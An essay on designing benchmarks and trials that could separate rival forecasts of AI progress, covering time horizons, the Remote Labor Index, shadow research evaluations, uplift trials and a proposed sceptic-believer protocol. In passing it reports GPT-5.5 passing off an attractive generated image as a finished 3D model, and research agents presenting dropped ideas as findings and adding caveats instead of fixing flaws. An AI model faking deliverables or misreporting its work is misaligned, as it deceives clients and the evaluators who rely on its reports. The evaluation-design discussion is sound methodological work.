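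Predictions about earlier steps can give people a reason to change their minds about a forecast before its deadline. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to check. Its author, who thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true, also describes the progress that would have to happen along the way. Anthropic's prediction becomes less likely well before its deadline if that progress doesn't happen, and the author has a reason to take it more seriously if it does.

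## Test designs that could separate rival forecasts of progress

Predictions about earlier steps can settle an argument only if the two sides predict results that differ by more than the measurement error. Otherwise both sides can claim the same result as support.

### How far apart two forecasts have to be

An online analysis of METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing spending. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

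Suppose a believer in rapid progress expects this pace to continue, while a sceptic expects a return to the older doubling time of 7 months. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon after t months is 27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | About 270 hours | About 90 hours | 3 |
| After two years | About 2,700 hours | About 290 hours | 9 |

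A threefold gap is hard to detect if the uncertainty range for a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the top of that range is 13 times the bottom. METR's first range for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as wide in relative terms.

After a year, the forecasts differ by 1.6 doublings. The range from 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, so the standard error is about 0.95 doublings. Growth is the difference between two measurements, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 × 0.95, or 1.3 doublings. The last column below gives the chance that a test would rule out the wrong forecast at the usual 95% level.

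| Design | Gap between forecasts (doublings) | Standard error | Chance of ruling out the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model now, one in a year | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23% |
| The same with four times as many tasks | 1.6 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Four models at each date | 1.6 | 0.67 | 67% |
| One model now, one in two years | 3.2 | 1.3 | 67% |
| Four times the tasks and four models | 1.6 | 0.34 | Over 99% |

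Extra tasks help most if they are about as long as the horizons in dispute. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. The new tasks also need measured human completion times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

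Extra models help less than the table suggests, because they all take the same tasks and so share some errors. A constant shared error doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, but one that increases with task length does.

Waiting longer widens the gap between the forecasts but makes the test harder to build. Testing the believer's forecast in two years would require tasks that take a person 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and nobody could time people on dozens of those. Month-long tasks (160 hours) are a more practical milestone. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that models would reach it in 2028 if their doubling time were six or seven months. At the current pace, starting from 27 hours, they would reach it around August 2027.

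### A secret task set that never changes

Lewis suspected that new benchmarks caused part of the apparent acceleration of 2024. Testers could rule this out by choosing a set of tasks once, keeping it secret and giving it to every new model for years under the same conditions.

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240, of which they keep 230 private. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for a copy of work originally worth an average of $633, so this was a cheap way to get human results for comparison. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Judges assess whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

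The Remote Labor Index has already tested one forecast. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who helped create the index, did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). The best agent at the time had succeeded on ten of the 240 projects (4.17%). A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%). Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence interval, but with 240 projects the standard error on Fable 5's score is about 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the rise. An early figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained.

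The test conditions changed while the tasks stayed the same. The first agents had one hour and at most $30 for each project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after an earlier change gave it more time and software, so those changes alone probably didn't cause the jump. The critic may have contributed. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the new setup would have separated the effect of the setup from that of the model, for at most $12,000 plus the cost of judging.

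Scoring has to stay the same too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, whose projects people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The AI judge then accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. With the AI judge's score, the improvement would have looked about sixfold instead of 2.5-fold. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it could miss fakes. GPT-5.5, for example, used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

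Human judges also need checking. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between its judges, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. If the pass rate in Scale's check was that low, the figure is weak evidence that the judges recognised good work. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. One of these, Krippendorff's α, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and Caban proposes a minimum of 0.8 when the scores will influence deployment decisions. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic.

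A fixed set of tasks also becomes outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks in another benchmark, GDPval, assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. And every test sends the tasks through the developers' servers, so a secret set becomes less secret each year.

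### Tasks that no model can have seen

Testers can avoid leaks by writing new tasks after a model's training has ended. This addresses the dispute over whether high scores come from ability or from practice on the test, but new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones.

An older model can serve as a control. Suppose a new model scores 70% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, while a model trained before either set existed scores 40% on both. The two sets are equally hard for the older model, so the new model's 20-point drop suggests that it was trained on the old tasks or similar ones. If the older model had also dropped by 20 points, the new tasks would probably be harder.

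The answers to unsolved research problems can't leak. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests building tests from these problems and mentions two projects that do, the open problems in FrontierMath and a collection called First Proof. Solving one is impressive, but failing to solve it means little when no human has solved it either. Solved problems also leave the set, so next year's score covers different problems. To measure a rate of progress, developers would have to announce in advance which problems they will attempt and how much they will spend, then report every failure.

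A third source of new tasks is research that people have finished but not published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

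One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without trouble. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours, and wrote up the negative results as findings. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness had similar problems.

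Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but ten could separate the rival forecasts quite cheaply. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Suppose its members therefore predict that reviewers will accept 80% of agents' papers by the end of that year, while a sceptic predicts 20%. Out of ten papers, they would expect eight and two acceptances respectively. If the 80% forecast is right, the chance of fewer than five acceptances is less than 1%, and so is the chance of more than five if the 20% forecast is right. The ten runs would cost about $30,000 for the models, plus computing for experiments, and each reviewer would need several days.

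The result would matter for forecasts of explosive progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the parts of research that AI can't speed up will limit the overall pace. If AI did 80% of the work 100 times faster and the rest no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 4.8. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended work. Because they are well-known sceptics, they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future tests.

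### Long projects judged blind

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, although papers this weak would probably have failed anyway. As models get closer to the standard, this bias could decide whether their papers pass.

Ordinary peer review hides who wrote a paper. In 2025, three AI-written papers went through it at a workshop of the AI conference ICLR, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because review at AI conferences is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Developers can also submit many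 papers and mention only the successes. If each of ten poor papers has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 89%.

A better design would give people and an agent the same question, then ask several independent experts to judge the unlabelled results. The organisers would announce the number of attempts beforehand. Judges might still learn to recognise a model's style, as on Arena.

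GDPval compares AI results directly with human ones on shorter work. OpenAI had experts write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts choose the better result or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%. Both benchmarks test paid professional work, but a believer could have cited the first result and a sceptic the second.

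The gap probably comes mainly from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the prompt and files contain nearly all the information the model needs. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects with video, 3D models and other media that AI handles badly. Neither benchmark lets the agent ask the client a question. Brand and Burnham therefore expect progress on both to show that AI is becoming more useful for separate tasks, but not that it can replace people in whole jobs. They also don't know whether GDPval's judges think like paying customers or respond to superficial features.

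Disputes about whether AI can do a task at all call for an open-world evaluation, the kind of long, realistic test in which an agent published an iPhone app. Kapoor and colleagues let people help an agent past incidental obstacles, such as a website's check for robots, because they want to find the limit of its abilities. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a test in which Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That single success would be enough to refute a claim that no AI could do this.

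Single demonstrations are much less useful for measuring a trend, especially if each one uses a new task. The group behind the app test plans a new evaluation every one to two months, according to Princeton University. To compare generations of models, it would also have to repeat some old evaluations. Anthropic did something similar when it had Claude run a small shop in its office. In the first phase, starting in June 2025, the agent lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. Anthropic reported weekly profits in the second phase, but the agent's performance depended on its customers, and journalists from the Wall Street Journal still persuaded it to give everything away.

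### Uplift trials with a fixed protocol

A repeated uplift trial would show whether better models make people faster at their real work. Each round would use the same type of worker, rate of pay, and methods for choosing tasks and recording time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication of its developer trial, but participants left out many of the tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

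The estimates were also too imprecise to settle most disputes. The confidence interval for returning developers was 47 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 12 points. A trial would need a standard error of about 7 points, and so nearly three times as much data, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% time saving from a 40% one. Wages alone for a trial of 800 two-hour tasks would come to $240,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR first paid.

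People who refuse to work without AI would still be missing from a trial however much data it collected. They might agree to a comparison in which a coin flip decides whether they use this year's model or one from a year ago. This would measure the benefit of a year's progress directly, though not the total benefit of AI. Developers retire old commercial models, so the older one should be an open-weight model that the organisers can keep running on their own computers.

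### Predictions from scores before the results are known

If benchmark scores contain information about real work, they should help predict it. A tester can check this by publishing a formula that turns scores into a prediction, then waiting for the outcome. To pass, the formula has to predict better than a simple rival, such as "next year will be like this year". Epoch's index would have failed a test like this in November. It rated Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal, but they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

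Predictions from people are easier to collect. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators before showing them any results.

| Prediction | Collaborators' view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer gives at least a weak accept | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Agent finds something that interests the original authors | 60% chance (median) | Yes, minor findings |
| Agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
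| Agent gets stuck on technical errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No, apart from one bug in the harness |

The last row is the most useful, because otherwise the collaborators could easily have remembered expecting weak judgement and strong engineering all along.

The freelance market offers a larger test. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects also come from Upwork freelancers, and agents' early successes were mostly in a few areas, such as audio, logos and report writing. Someone could publish agents' success rate in each of the index's 23 categories now, and predict that clients will post fewer jobs by the end of 2027 in the categories where agents do best.

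With only 23 categories, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. A failed prediction would also be hard to interpret, because cheaper work can raise demand even where AI does most of it. The test costs very little, but it gives better evidence about whether the index predicts economic change than about what AI can do.

### A protocol for a sceptic and a believer

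Suppose a sceptic and a believer in near-term AGI want to settle as much of their dispute as they can. They might sign the following agreement in January 2027.

| Part | Agreed rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | By January 2029, an AI system on public sale can complete most professional computer projects without human help |
| Predictions | The believer expects judges to accept 70% of its results, and the sceptic 30% |
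| Tasks | 200 projects, drawn at random from jobs that clients paid for after the system's training ended |
| Harness | Settings available to every customer, one attempt, and a spending limit equal to the professional's fee |
| Human comparison | A second professional does each project from the same brief |
| Judging | Three professionals in the field see both results without labels and say whether a client should accept each one |
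| Analysis | The result is the share of AI projects that at least two judges accept, with a 95% interval |
| Stopping date | 31 January 2029 |

The random draw covers all types of computer work, in proportion to what clients spend on them. It includes jobs that require contact with the client, which the Remote Labor Index leaves out. For these, the organisers hire someone to play the client and answer questions. The believer names one system before the draw, because testing ten systems and counting the best would favour the believer, just as choosing the best of several harnesses inflates a score. The organisers also report a score with a common harness, but they don't use it to decide the dispute.

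The test needs a second professional because the first one's work has already satisfied a client, and another competent person might still fail with the same brief. If judges accept less than 80% of the second professionals' results, the briefs are unclear or the judges are too strict, and the test is void. The judges also see some deliberately unfinished work, to check that they reject it. This check is worthwhile because, on a benchmark Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

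The wording of a brief can also affect the result. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmark designers usually write each question in only one way, although small changes in phrasing can shift a model's score. Repeating a test with the same wording doesn't remove this error, so the organisers have someone rewrite every brief, then flip a coin to decide which version both the AI and the second professional receive.

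Projects in the same field tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 of them may carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error would then be about 5 percentage points. The believer wins if the whole 95% interval lies above 50%, the sceptic if it lies below, and otherwise the test is a draw. If the true share is 70% or 30%, the right side wins about 99% of the time. If it is 55%, the test ends in a draw about four times in five, which is reasonable because both predictions were far from the true share.

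The organisers also run new models on a separate secret set every six months, so both sides can follow the trend. These rounds don't count towards the verdict. If either side could claim victory in any of five rounds, each with a 5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one false win could be as high as 23%.

At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 a project, the second professionals would cost about $127,000, and the AI runs would cost at most the same. Paying $50 for each of the 1,200 verdicts would bring the final round to a little over $300,000. A company or government that has to plan around the answer could easily afford this, though it is a lot for a bet between two people.

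After the test, both sides may have to narrow the claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a procedure from educational testing that fits this case. The testers define the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and limit the conclusion to what the surviving assumptions support. For example, if the AI passed 80% of the self-contained projects but 20% of those that involved a client, the overall pass rate would hide the most important finding. Both sides should say in advance which breakdowns they will examine, because if they examine enough of them, one will look striking by chance.

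### Disagreements that would remain

The sceptic could lose and still deny that the system is AGI. The system might fail at physical work or need far more training than a person does, and Tim Maudlin would still ask how it produced its answers. The two sides can agree to define AGI by the test, but that wouldn't bind anyone else.

The protocol also can't show how society would be affected if a believer won. In METR's forecasting pilot, the disagreement about extreme effects on society was partly about physical limits and how people would respond, and a test of AI systems measures neither.

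Forecasts are hardest to test when they agree until shortly before a sudden change. Suppose the believer expects AI to improve gradually at most work until it fully automates AI research in 2030, and to surpass people at everything soon afterwards. The believer could then predict the same 30% for January 2029 as the sceptic. They would have to look for a difference between their forecasts for AI research itself, and if they expected the same results there too, no test before 2030 could separate the two forecasts.
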